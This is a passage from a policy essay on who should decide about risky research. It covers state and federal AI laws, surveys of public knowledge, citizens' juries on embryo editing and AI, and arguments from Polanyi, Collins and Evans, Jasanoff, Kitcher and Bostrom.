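Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, faced lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department, and replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version relies mainly on notices to the public. Critics of early regulation can cite Colorado as their best evidence that legislators can act too soon, arguing that the state wrote rules for a technology it did not yet understand. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complains that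 the change removed important safety and testing requirements, and on that view Colorado gave in to pressure.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 is harder to answer. Legislators base rules on what they can measure, and a model's computing budget is only a rough guide to what it can do. Companies may then put effort into passing the checks instead of improving safety, while voters assume that somebody has judged the models safe. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a further objection from CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, that differing state rules burden small businesses most. This is a fair point about AI laws in general, but the frontier laws place their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

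Waiting for firm evidence of catastrophic risk is also dangerous, because that evidence might come from a catastrophe. Without a law, each developer decides what to disclose, whether to keep its promises and when to stop. At the same debate, Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The charge of acting too early is fairly weak against the state laws now in place, because they ban no model and officials can learn from the reports before deciding whether to demand more. Newsom's worry about false security applies more strongly, because the laws let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The laws also take some power away from other non-specialists. California and Illinois both forbid cities to make their own rules on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, so a city there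 could not do for AI what Cambridge did for recombinant DNA in 1976.

Congress could override the states. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, uses the 10^26 threshold and would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both chambers in November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed overriding only weaker state laws. She also proposed requiring disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. If the revised bill passes, someone will still have to decide whether each state's law is stronger or weaker than the federal one, and companies that disagree can challenge the decision in court.

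## What the public knows, and how citizens' juries judge

Scientists who meet public opposition to their work often assume that people would support it if they understood it better. Critics call this belief the deficit model because it attributes opposition to a lack of knowledge that science teaching could correct. If the model is correct, people should accept risky research more readily as they learn about it, and governments could reasonably educate the public before consulting it. Surveys only weakly support the model, and one survey about pathogen research found the opposite of what it predicts.

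### What people know

The deficit model has some basis. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts were more favourable to science in general, though the link was weak and varied from one technology to another.

Tests of scientific literacy mostly cover school science and basic methods. In the Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About Science* (2019), adults answered about 7 of 11 questions correctly on average. Roughly six in ten recognised that a trial of a new drug needs a control group that does not receive the drug. The test did not cover virus containment or the training of AI models, so it is a poor guide to how well someone would judge either.

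Pollsters have mostly asked people how familiar they feel with gain-of-function research. In May 2026, 15 per cent of 1,060 likely American voters said they were very familiar with it, 23 per cent somewhat familiar and 29 per cent not at all familiar, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026). Someone who has followed the arguments over COVID-19 may feel familiar with the term without knowing what the experiments involve.

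More people have direct experience of AI. In a 2025 survey in French-speaking Switzerland, 87 per cent of respondents had used an AI tool, but only 47 per cent considered themselves familiar with AI. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, published the results in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Only about a tenth of the people the centre wrote to replied, and it suspects that the technical subject discouraged some of the others, so familiarity in the whole population may be lower.

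Americans are split over whether public opinion should shape science policy. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues surveyed 7,066 adults in autumn 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* (2026). They found that 49 per cent thought public opinion should play an important role in policy on scientific issues, while 51 per cent thought such issues were too complex for the average person. Only 34 per cent agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public. Many people apparently doubt their own grasp of the science but still do not want scientists to decide what it should be used for.

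### A survey that gave people information

MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research*, studied how learning about dangerous pathogen research affects people's views. They believed theirs was the first survey of the general public on the subject. In 2017, 604 adults in Australia and the United States completed it online. The researchers excluded 52 who worked in medical research, infectious disease research or law enforcement, which left 274 Australians and 278 Americans. Participants answered questions, read background information and case studies in stages, and then answered the same questions again.

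At the start, 23 per cent had heard of dual-use research of concern (DURC). After the reading, participants were more worried on every measure:

| Answer | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering influenza viruses is unacceptable | 28% | 44% |
| Not confident that laboratories store engineered viruses securely | 35% | 52% |
| Genetically engineered organisms may threaten my health | 49% | 55% |
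| The risk of a laboratory accident is high or very high | 29% | 42% |
| The risk of bioterrorism is high or very high | 34% | 44% |

About two-thirds of participants gave the same answer on acceptability both times. Of these 367 people, 106 were unsure both times, although MacIntyre and colleagues describe the whole group as having fixed views. The published counts imply that 109 people switched to "unacceptable", 73 from "unsure" and 36 from "acceptable". Only 20 people who first called the work unacceptable changed their minds.

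The deficit model would predict the reverse, though one result partly fits it. After the reading, people with more education had about half the odds of giving a higher rating to the risk of an accident or of bioterrorism. There was no such link beforehand. Better-educated people may have understood the material differently or trusted laboratories more, and the survey data don't show which. Formal education is also a rough proxy for knowledge of pathogen research.

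The survey's main weakness is that it had no control group. Some people may have changed their answers because repeated questions about accidents and terrorism made them think about danger. A second group that answered the same questions without reading the material would have shown how much of the change came from it.

The choice of material matters too. MacIntyre and colleagues describe it as factual and non-partisan, but they acknowledge that their framing may have introduced bias, and MacIntyre had already published warnings about engineered pathogens. A factual text by Ron Fouchier on his laboratory's safeguards might have moved opinion the other way. Everyone answered in a single survey, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. The sample was small, came from two rich countries, and predates COVID-19. The study shows that information can reduce support for this research, but not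 what a fully informed public would think.

### Does knowledge divide people?

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested the deficit model, which attributes low concern to ignorance. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change, and measured their scientific literacy and skill with numbers. The people with the highest scores were very slightly less worried on average, whereas the deficit model predicts that they would be the most worried.

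Kahan and colleagues also asked about people's values, and found that the average combined two opposite trends. Higher scores went with slightly more concern about the climate among people who favoured equality and collective action, but with less concern among those who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among their highest-scoring members. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people have a personal interest in agreeing with their own group, and that those with more skill are better at finding reasons to do so.

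In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) used a large, nationally representative American survey and found a similar pattern on more subjects. On stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, political and religious groups differed more among people with more education or scientific knowledge. On climate change, this was true only of political groups. They found little such polarization over nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

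Both studies measured people at only one point in time, so they cannot show that learning science makes anyone more partisan. Later research has challenged the explanation in particular. In a separate experiment, Kahan's team had found that people were more likely to misread data that contradicted their politics, and that this bias was stronger among those who were good with numbers. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and did not find the stronger bias. *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2021) suggests that skilled reasoners may instead judge new evidence by what they already believe. Two such people could disagree because they had trusted different sources for years, without either trying to defend a group.

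In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023) also questioned how common the pattern is. They examined a wide range of contentious issues and found surprisingly little partisan disagreement on most of them. Basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of accepting the scientific view. This renews support for part of the deficit model, at least for questions of fact. It does not help much in deciding whether to allow an experiment, where there may be no scientific view to accept.

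Public opinion on pathogen research may now resemble opinion on climate change more than opinion on nanotechnology, because Americans' views on the origin of COVID-19 divide by party, as does their trust in scientists. Mackey and colleagues found that 68 per cent of Democrats but only 35 per cent of Republicans thought scientists act in the public's best interests. If the resemblance holds, better teaching about viruses would probably not produce agreement on whether to fund the riskiest experiments.

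### Knowing facts and knowing how to question experts

A person can know many scientific facts and still be unable to tell a strong study from a weak one. In another 2017 paper, *Development and validation of the Scientific Reasoning Scale*, Drummond and Fischhoff tested people's ability to evaluate scientific evidence. Participants had to judge, for example, whether a correlation proves that one thing caused another. People with higher scores were more likely to agree with scientists on contentious topics, even after the researchers controlled for education, politics, religion and ordinary scientific literacy.

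Questioning an expert also requires knowing what the expert might not know. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 (*Misunderstood misunderstanding*, 1992). Rain had left radioactive caesium on their hills, and government scientists said at first that restrictions on selling sheep would last about three weeks. The scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which hold it tightly. In the peaty soil of the hills, it kept passing into the grass, and some restrictions lasted for decades. The farmers knew far less about radioactivity than the scientists did, but they knew their land and could see that the scientists' advice didn't account for it.

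A lay panel on pathogen research would need skill in questioning evidence more than technical knowledge. Its members should be able to ask where an escape rate came from, who had checked it and what it left out, but they would not have to know how a flu virus attaches to a cell. The Cambridge residents of 1976 learned to ask such questions over several months. A survey participant who reads a few paragraphs alone cannot ask anything, which is a good reason to study groups that question witnesses in person.

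### The British jury on embryo editing

In September 2022, 21 people spent four days near Cambridge, England, discussing whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. British law bans the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Wellcome Connecting Science paid for the jury and describes the process in detail in its *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022). The funder promotes public engagement with genetics and belongs to the same organisation as a major genome research institute.

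All the jurors had a genetic condition or a close relative with one, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The organisers wanted patients because patients would be the first to be offered the technique. A charity for people with genetic conditions advertised the places, and the organisers chose 24 people from 95 eligible applicants by a random draw within set categories. Three fell ill beforehand. Of the remaining 21, seven had a genetic condition, nine were parents of someone who did, and five were other close relatives. Each juror received £800 and expenses.

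Jurors heard two lead experts and ten witnesses over the first two days, including scientists, genetic counsellors, ethicists on both sides, a disabled critic of genome editing, and Christian and Muslim speakers. They could question most of the speakers directly. The organisers told them to assume that editing would one day be completely accurate, so that they could concentrate on ethics. This was sensible, but it limits what the jury can tell us about pathogen research, where much of the dispute is about the size of the risk. A jury on gain-of-function research would have to hear rival estimates of that risk and decide what to do about the disagreement.

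| Vote | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of day 2, after the evidence | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| End of day 4 | 17 | 4 | 0 |

The organisers also held a more detailed vote on day 3, on a scale from 0 to 10. Nineteen jurors chose 6 or higher. The most popular answer, with nine votes, was that the government should consider a change only with strong guarantees and conditions. Nobody chose 0, which meant never. This may explain why *UK Citizens’ Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, the independent evaluation by Curato, Parry and van Dijk, states that all the jurors favoured considering a change, although four voted no at the end. Some of those four may have objected only to acting now.

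Anna Middleton, who led the project, says in Wellcome Connecting Science's *Citizens jury votes for government to begin serious discussion* that she saw individuals' views shift over the four days. The published votes do not measure how far the evidence changed opinions, because the jurors did not vote before hearing it.

The jury made 15 recommendations. It wanted embryo editing available only when no alternative existed, for medical conditions that met a clear framework, and through public health services. It also wanted protection against discrimination by insurers, and a continuing role for patients in any decision. These requirements are more useful to a legislator than the vote, because they show what the supporters wanted in return for their support.

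The jury seems to have had little effect on policy. No public body had commissioned it, so nobody in government had to reply. A critical blog post, *What’s the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), said two years later that the briefing the organisers had promised to policymakers was still unavailable.

### Public deliberation on AI

The Swiss survey was also the first step in choosing the members of a citizens' assembly on AI. The federal statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered the questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by lot, with weights to balance age, sex, education and politics. The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. It heard from Professor Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, two members of the national parliament, and Olga Baranova of the organisation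 CH++.

The assembly agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit good practice, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In the earlier survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The preamble to the assembly's report calls for limits on AI's autonomous decisions, but none of the 20 proposals deals with when a developer may train or release a dangerous model. The participants chose their own topics, and perhaps jobs and education seemed closer to their lives. Judging by the list of speakers, they also heard from no specialist in catastrophic risk.

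On average, the 39 people who completed the exit survey reported a more favourable view of AI than before. Arnesen, Tai and Serban's *Deliberation and AI Optimism* also cites earlier research in which deliberation increased optimism about AI. In MacIntyre's survey, by contrast, information made people more wary of pathogen research. The effect of learning on opinion evidently depends on what people learn and whether they can discuss it.

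The EPFL AI Center reported no control group, so news about AI during that fortnight could have affected the result. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a stronger design, which compared participants' answers with those of control groups. In October 2025 the lab held a deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, studies and discusses the issue, and answers again. It brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Participants considered proposals from an AI law that Colorado has since replaced. The law covered software that makes or informs decisions about people, rather than chatbots.

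In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in health care. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jury made 25 recommendations and called for strong legislation. Its central belief was that AI should always work alongside humans.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that when speakers in a discussion supported a position, the group's opinion tended to shift towards it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but not when they made new arguments. The finding about justification is encouraging, though well-justified arguments may also come from confident speakers whom others would have followed anyway.

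### Are the groups too small?

James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, argues that a jury of about 25 people cannot speak for the public. In Fishkin, in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, he makes two statistical complaints: nobody can check whether so small a group resembles the population, and nobody can tell whether its changes of opinion are more than chance. If a group were a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error for a result near 50 per cent would be about 98 divided by the square root of n, in percentage points:

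| Group | Members | Margin of error, if it were a simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| British jury on embryo editing | 21 | ±21 points |
| Irish jury on AI in health care | 24 | ±20 points |
| Swiss assembly on AI | 40 | ±15 points |
| American deliberative poll on AI, national group | 202 | ±7 points |

Even these margins understate the possible error, because people decide whether to take part. In Switzerland, 49 per cent of those available for the assembly had been to university, compared with 44 per cent of all survey respondents. The weighted draw brought the figure down to 37.5 per cent, but it could not correct for differences that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in AI. Larger groups have the same problem if the people who volunteer are unrepresentative.

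Fishkin also worries that small groups press their members to agree, so his polls collect opinions in confidential questionnaires. The British organisers used an anonymous vote on day 3, and jurors openly disagreed until the end, so the pressure was not overwhelming. But Curato and colleagues observed that some jurors from ethnic minorities struggled to get others to discuss unequal access to health care. The three people who had fallen ill were all Black British, so these jurors had fewer allies.

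Defenders of juries reply that a group of 21 can reveal conditions and objections that a questionnaire's author would have missed, even though it cannot measure what share of the country supports embryo editing. Oliver Bower, a scientist who gave evidence to the British jury, told the evaluators that surveys reach many more people but collect only superficial information. This defence is convincing if organisers present the jury's reasons as its main result, but weaker when they publicise the vote, as Wellcome Connecting Science did, because readers may take the 17 to 4 result as a measure of public opinion.

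### Who frames the question

Several British jurors objected that the question made it hard to say no, because it asked whether there were "any" circumstances in which the government should "consider" a change. The organisers made a good correction by adding the 0 to 10 scale, but they returned to the original question for the final vote. Most jurors who answered the evaluators' questionnaire nevertheless thought the original question was the right one.

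In Switzerland, the organiser's own professor gave the main introduction to AI, and in one of their proposals the participants called for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as an example. They may have reached that view independently, since 57 per cent of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could judge only the fairness of what they heard and might not notice if a critic was missing.

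AI companies have a larger interest in the outcome. Arnesen and colleagues analyse a four-country deliberative poll that Stanford ran with Meta, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab runs a forum on AI agents with several companies. Participants have some influence because companies can use the results to change their products. But the companies may prefer to ask how an agent should behave rather than whether to build it.

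Organisers can reduce these problems. Fishkin recommends that an advisory board whose members hold opposing views approve the briefing material, and that experts from both sides answer questions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Need Public Policy for Human Gene Editing, Heatwaves, or Asteroids?*, a 2021 article by people who run public forums, describes another safeguard. Before a forum on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, experts wanted to discuss different ways of governing the technology. Some members of the public in a preparatory group asked whether anyone should use it at all, so the organisers added the option of not using it. A jury on pathogen research could likewise be allowed to recommend that nobody do a certain experiment, as well as choose between safety rules.

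These safeguards still depend on the organisers. A more demanding test would have supporters and critics of the research run separate juries on the same question. If the juries reached similar conclusions, the framing probably did not decide the result.

### Whether anyone has to listen

The panels on embryo editing and AI could only advise, and most had no government body waiting for their advice. Some British jurors told the evaluators they hoped Parliament would act quickly, but most expected their work to be one small contribution to a longer debate. The Swiss organisers plan to circulate the 20 proposals and look for ways to bring them into future debates.

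Panels have had more effect when a government commissioned them. In 2017 South Korea suspended construction of two nuclear reactors and held a deliberative poll on whether to finish them. About 60 per cent of the 471 participants voted to finish, and the government resumed building. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020), in *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, credit Irish assemblies with helping to change the law on same-sex marriage and abortion. The whole electorate made the final decisions in referendums, so the changes did not rest on a small panel's authority alone.

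Panels can also influence officials less directly. The forum organisers claim that a 2014 event on asteroids contributed to NASA's decision to set up a planetary defence office. NASA might have done so anyway, and the claim comes from people who want governments to hold more such forums.

Dryzek and colleagues propose a global assembly of at least 100 people on genome editing. It would have no legal power, but they think it could gain influence by arranging links with governments and international bodies before it met. A global panel would suit pathogen research particularly well, because people in every country share the risk of a pandemic. But it would be harder to run than a national one, because its members would speak many languages and governments might interfere in their selection.

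In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, a governing party. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* urges Britain to create a permanent one. A permanent assembly could return to a subject as the technology changed, and ask what ministers had done with its earlier advice. But a government could ignore it as easily as a temporary one unless it promised in advance to answer each recommendation.

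## Arguments over who should decide

Most of the citizens' panels on embryo editing and AI had no power over the work they discussed. Whether such panels should have more power depends on what entitles anyone to decide about risky research. Philosophers and sociologists have proposed several grounds, including knowledge of the field, relevant experience and exposure to the danger. Others base their arguments on the need to restrain the least cautious laboratory.

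### Scientific self-government

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, made the classic case for letting scientists run science. Michael Polanyi had been a professor of physical chemistry in Manchester when many British scientists wanted the state to direct research towards public welfare, an aim he called impossible. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. They work fastest if everyone can see the whole puzzle and each adds a piece wherever one fits. If a manager directed every move, the group would do no better than the manager alone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

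1. Science advances fastest when the most competent person decides on each step.
2. Scientists can work out who that is by reading one another's results, and no central authority can.
3. Nobody can foresee the practical uses of a discovery, so nobody can steer research towards the useful ones.
4. Society should therefore let scientists choose their own problems, and fund them on the advice of other scientists.

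To support the third premise, Polanyi recalled a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked about technical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

In his argument about how fast knowledge grows, Polanyi did not mention people whom the research might hurt. He wrote that scientists judge one another's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. An experiment that makes a deadly virus spread more easily could score well on all three. He also compared science to a market, but markets are bad at handling harm to outsiders, and an escaped virus would harm outsiders as a factory does when it pollutes a river.

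A defender of Polanyi could reply that harm is as unpredictable as benefit. This is a good reply for early theoretical physics, since Einstein could not have known that his work would contribute to a bomb, and a safety board in 1905 would have had nothing to examine. But the philosophers Heather Douglas and T. Y. Branch, quoted in The New Atlantis, hold scientists responsible only for the foreseeable effects of their work, and the bird flu researchers could foresee the danger because they set out to make H5N1 spread through the air. Their supporters also defended the experiments by predicting better surveillance and vaccines, so they cannot consistently claim that nobody can predict what research will lead to.

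Polanyi claimed less than his reputation suggests. He excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument, so it does not cover most frontier AI. He also accepted that society might come to abhor some research and stop whole branches of it: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions need a more moderate form. One moderate version would let society set limits that protect outsiders and let scientists choose freely within them. Polanyi's argument still counts against a legislature telling virologists which proteins to study.

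### Limits by expertise

If scientists should not decide alone, someone has to say which outsiders should join them. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, complained that their fellow sociologists had shown why technical decisions should involve more people than certified scientists, but had never said where to stop. Their answer rests on experience:

1. Governments often have to decide before scientists agree, because politics moves faster than research.
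2. People with long experience of a subject judge its technical questions better than people without it, whether or not they have a degree.
3. Most citizens lack that experience, and so do most scientists from other fields.
4. Only people with relevant experience should therefore judge the technical questions, while everyone may take part in the political ones.

"The Third Wave of Science Studies" distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to add to a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to hold a useful conversation with people who work in it. The Cumbrian sheep farmers who understood their own soil had contributory but not interactional expertise. Scientists admitted AIDS activists in San Francisco to discussions about drug trials only after the activists had learned the language of medical research.

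A thought experiment separates expertise from political rights. Suppose that just before the Chernobyl accident, London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms and kept the farmers on as managers. The right to be heard as owners would have passed to the financiers overnight, but all the knowledge of sheep would have stayed with the farmers. Collins and Evans contrast the two kinds of contribution:

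| | Political questions | Technical questions |
|---|---|---|
| What entitles someone to take part | A stake in the result | Relevant skill or experience |
| How people contribute | A vote or survey could represent them | In person, because they must respond to new findings |
| Whether someone else can stand in | Yes, for example a solicitor | No, because nobody can exercise a skill on another's behalf |

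Two public demonstrations in 1984 illustrate the danger of asking everyone to judge technical evidence, because viewers could see what happened but did not know what to look for. Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built for spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. The board's chairman invited television viewers to conclude that the flasks were safe. Specialists pointed out that the board had removed the wagon's wheels and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which might have damaged the flask. In California, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel designed to reduce fires. The plane burned spectacularly and newspapers called the fuel a failure, although experts thought that some passengers could have escaped.

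On this view, a laboratory technician who has dealt with torn gloves for twenty years is an expert on accidental infection, but a Nobel laureate in chemistry is not. However, it is hard to decide which questions are technical. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, objects that experts usually decide this themselves, which keeps their value judgments out of public debate. The organisers of Asilomar, for instance, limited the subject to laboratory hazards and left out deliberate misuse.

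Collins and Evans accept that the boundary is blurred but answer that some cases still fall clearly on one side or the other. They also give politics a larger role where the science is unsettled. They expect specialists to settle some disputes eventually, such as whether a certain genetically modified potato harms rats. Other questions, such as the long-term ecological effects of modified crops, may involve systems too complex to predict, and for these they think the public's larger role should be permanent. The rate of laboratory infections looks like the first kind of question, since better accident records could largely settle it. The course of a pandemic looks more like the second, because it depends partly on how people behave.

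Collins and Evans admit that they have little to say about how to decide which fields count as expertise, and they do not explain how to weigh one kind of expertise against another. Their scheme still gives a good reason not to settle technical questions, such as how often gloves tear, by a vote. But it does not give experts the last word on whether to run an experiment, which Cardiff University's summary of Collins's work calls "always a political decision".

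### A say for people at risk

In Undark's *Risky Science and Public Consent*, a podcast, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that decisions about risky science should include everyone whom it affects. Her position can be set out briefly:

1. People are entitled to a say in decisions that expose them to serious harm.
2. Some research exposes people far outside the laboratory to serious harm.
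3. Those people are therefore entitled to a say in whether it goes ahead.

Research ethics already applies the first premise to volunteers in medical trials. The New Atlantis describes a 2015 paper in which Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson proposed extending the principles of research ethics to dangerous pathogen experiments. They drew on the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi medical crimes, which allows experiments on people only if no other method would yield the same benefits.

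Alta Charo, a law professor and bioethicist, objects on the same podcast that the public cannot accurately judge a particular experiment. After her talks on genetically engineered mosquitoes, people have told her they feared a bite would turn them into mosquitoes. She wants the public to say how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will tolerate, and then to hand the decision to technical experts appointed through democratic processes. Pamuk replies that misunderstanding is a reason to explain the science better, and that if officials release the mosquitoes over people's objections, people will be just as frightened and will trust scientists even less.

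Pamuk and Charo differ mainly over large choices, such as whether to allow geoengineering or heritable gene editing at all. Pamuk would let randomly chosen citizens make some of these choices, perhaps in a "science court" where opposing experts argue in front of a citizen jury, but would not put the approval of a single drug to a vote. Charo does not want experts to decide what society values, but is wary of creating a new government body without more detail. Evidence from existing juries suggests that ordinary people can weigh such arguments if they have time and can question witnesses.

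A pandemic creates a harder problem because it puts everyone in the world at risk. If having a say meant individual consent, one refusal among about 8 billion people could stop an experiment. Stopping it might also expose people to a natural pandemic that the research could have helped prevent, and they would not have consented to that either. Having a say therefore has to mean being represented. Pamuk suggests that a country could hold a large citizens' convention even for experiments with global consequences, since some authority must fund or permit the work. But an American convention would represent only about 4 per cent of the people at risk.

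A global assembly, such as the one Dryzek and colleagues proposed for genome editing, would be fairer but would have no government to carry out its decisions. A national government could at least count deaths abroad equally with deaths at home when assessing an experiment. This would protect foreigners' interests without giving them a say, and voters might object to paying for it.

Charo also points to insurers, who can refuse to cover a project that seems too dangerous. She thinks a negligent private university might be liable for some of the wider damage from an escape, but public universities often have legal immunity. Insurance could make laboratories more careful about ordinary accidents. It would do less to prevent a pandemic, because the damages would exceed what any university could pay, and liability beyond that point gives a university no further reason to be careful.

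### Well-ordered science and technologies of humility

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, offers a standard for democratic control in his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls research "well-ordered" when it matches what an ideal group of representatives would choose. His reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. Which scientific questions matter depends partly on what people need and value.
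2. Scientists have no special authority over other people's needs and values.
3. A simple vote would also choose badly, because many voters would not know what the research could achieve.
4. The research agenda should therefore match what representatives of every viewpoint would choose after learning about the science and about one another's needs.

Nobody can observe this ideal discussion, so a minister or a laboratory head could claim that it would support whatever they already wanted. Kitcher can reply that he is offering a standard for judging institutions, which they may meet in different ways. The standard does help with particular cases such as the bird flu dispute, where one could ask whether a well-informed person in a poor country, who would probably wait longest for a vaccine, would still accept the experiments. If not, the researchers would need a better justification than the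 benefit to rich countries. A citizens' jury that hears opposing experts is a rough, small-scale version of the ideal.

Jasanoff is more concerned with what experts and representatives leave out. She calls risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris" because they concentrate on known dangers and make the result look complete. Tests of toxic chemicals, for instance, have become very refined but still assume that people meet one chemical at a time. These methods also make it hard for anyone to object in other terms. Fouchier and Lipsitch could argue for years about expected deaths per laboratory, but someone who doubted that the research was worth doing at all had no number to contribute. Her argument is:

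1. Methods of prediction leave out unknown dangers and hide value judgments.
2. Letting citizens take part does not correct this if experts have already framed the question.
3. Governments therefore also need regular ways to examine what prediction leaves out, which she calls "technologies of humility".

She suggests four subjects for them: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For the ferret experiments, reviewers might ask whether better surveillance was the right goal, who would fall ill first after an escape, which countries would receive a vaccine, and how anyone would find out if the safety estimates were wrong.

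An official who must approve or refuse a grant by Friday could object that Jasanoff's questions don't settle the decision. She wants them to supplement the calculations, so the official would still have an estimate of the risk. The questions are most useful early on, when a funder can still choose a different project, and less useful for a borderline proposal, on which two equally humble reviewers may disagree.

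### Restraining everyone at once

The arguments so far assume that if the right people refuse a project, it will stop. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, questioned this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Suppose that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, somebody would probably use one. The argument for stronger control follows:

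1. Continued invention may eventually give many people the means to cause a catastrophe.
2. At least a few of them would do so, through malice, recklessness or error.
3. Present governments cannot watch everyone or make all countries cooperate.
4. Unless research changes course, civilisation would therefore need much stronger policing and global government to survive such a discovery.

A state able to watch everybody could become a tyranny, and a worldwide one would leave nowhere to escape to. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and presents the hypothesis only as a possibility. Narrower controls might also be enough in some cases. For example, mandatory screening of DNA orders would make one route to a dangerous virus harder without mass surveillance.

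Letting individuals decide for themselves can go wrong even when they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several people who each want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. If they all follow their own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, because whoever is most optimistic will take it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues propose to remedy this with a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone.

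Suppose that 20 groups could each carry out an experiment that is in fact too dangerous, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − 0.95^20, about 64 per cent. The risk falls quickly if a group may proceed only when others share its view:

| Groups that must judge the experiment safe | Chance that the dangerous experiment goes ahead |
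|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |

These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently, but scientists read the same journals and often trust the same safety review. If all 20 groups relied on one review with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them went ahead would be only 5 per cent. But requiring four groups to agree would no longer help, because all 20 would be wrong at once. If the groups formed four blocs, each with one shared opinion, the chance that at least one bloc went ahead would be about 19 per cent. Second opinions are therefore most valuable when they come from people who have used different evidence.

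The same calculation shows the risk of giving every group a veto. If each of the 20 groups had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe experiment dangerous, and any one of them could block it, the chance of it being blocked would also be 64 per cent. In this simple example, requiring three or four approvals works better than either extreme, because a safe experiment would almost certainly receive them.

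The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who acted against the consensus have made discoveries and exposed wrongdoing. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* cites leaks about weapons technology as an example of the curse, but a leak can also tell citizens about a programme they would have opposed. A supporter of the principle could answer that past success is a poor guide to actions that could destroy everything, because no earlier failure was on that scale. That argument is a reasonable case for conformity when the harm would be vast and irreversible, but it does not apply to most research.

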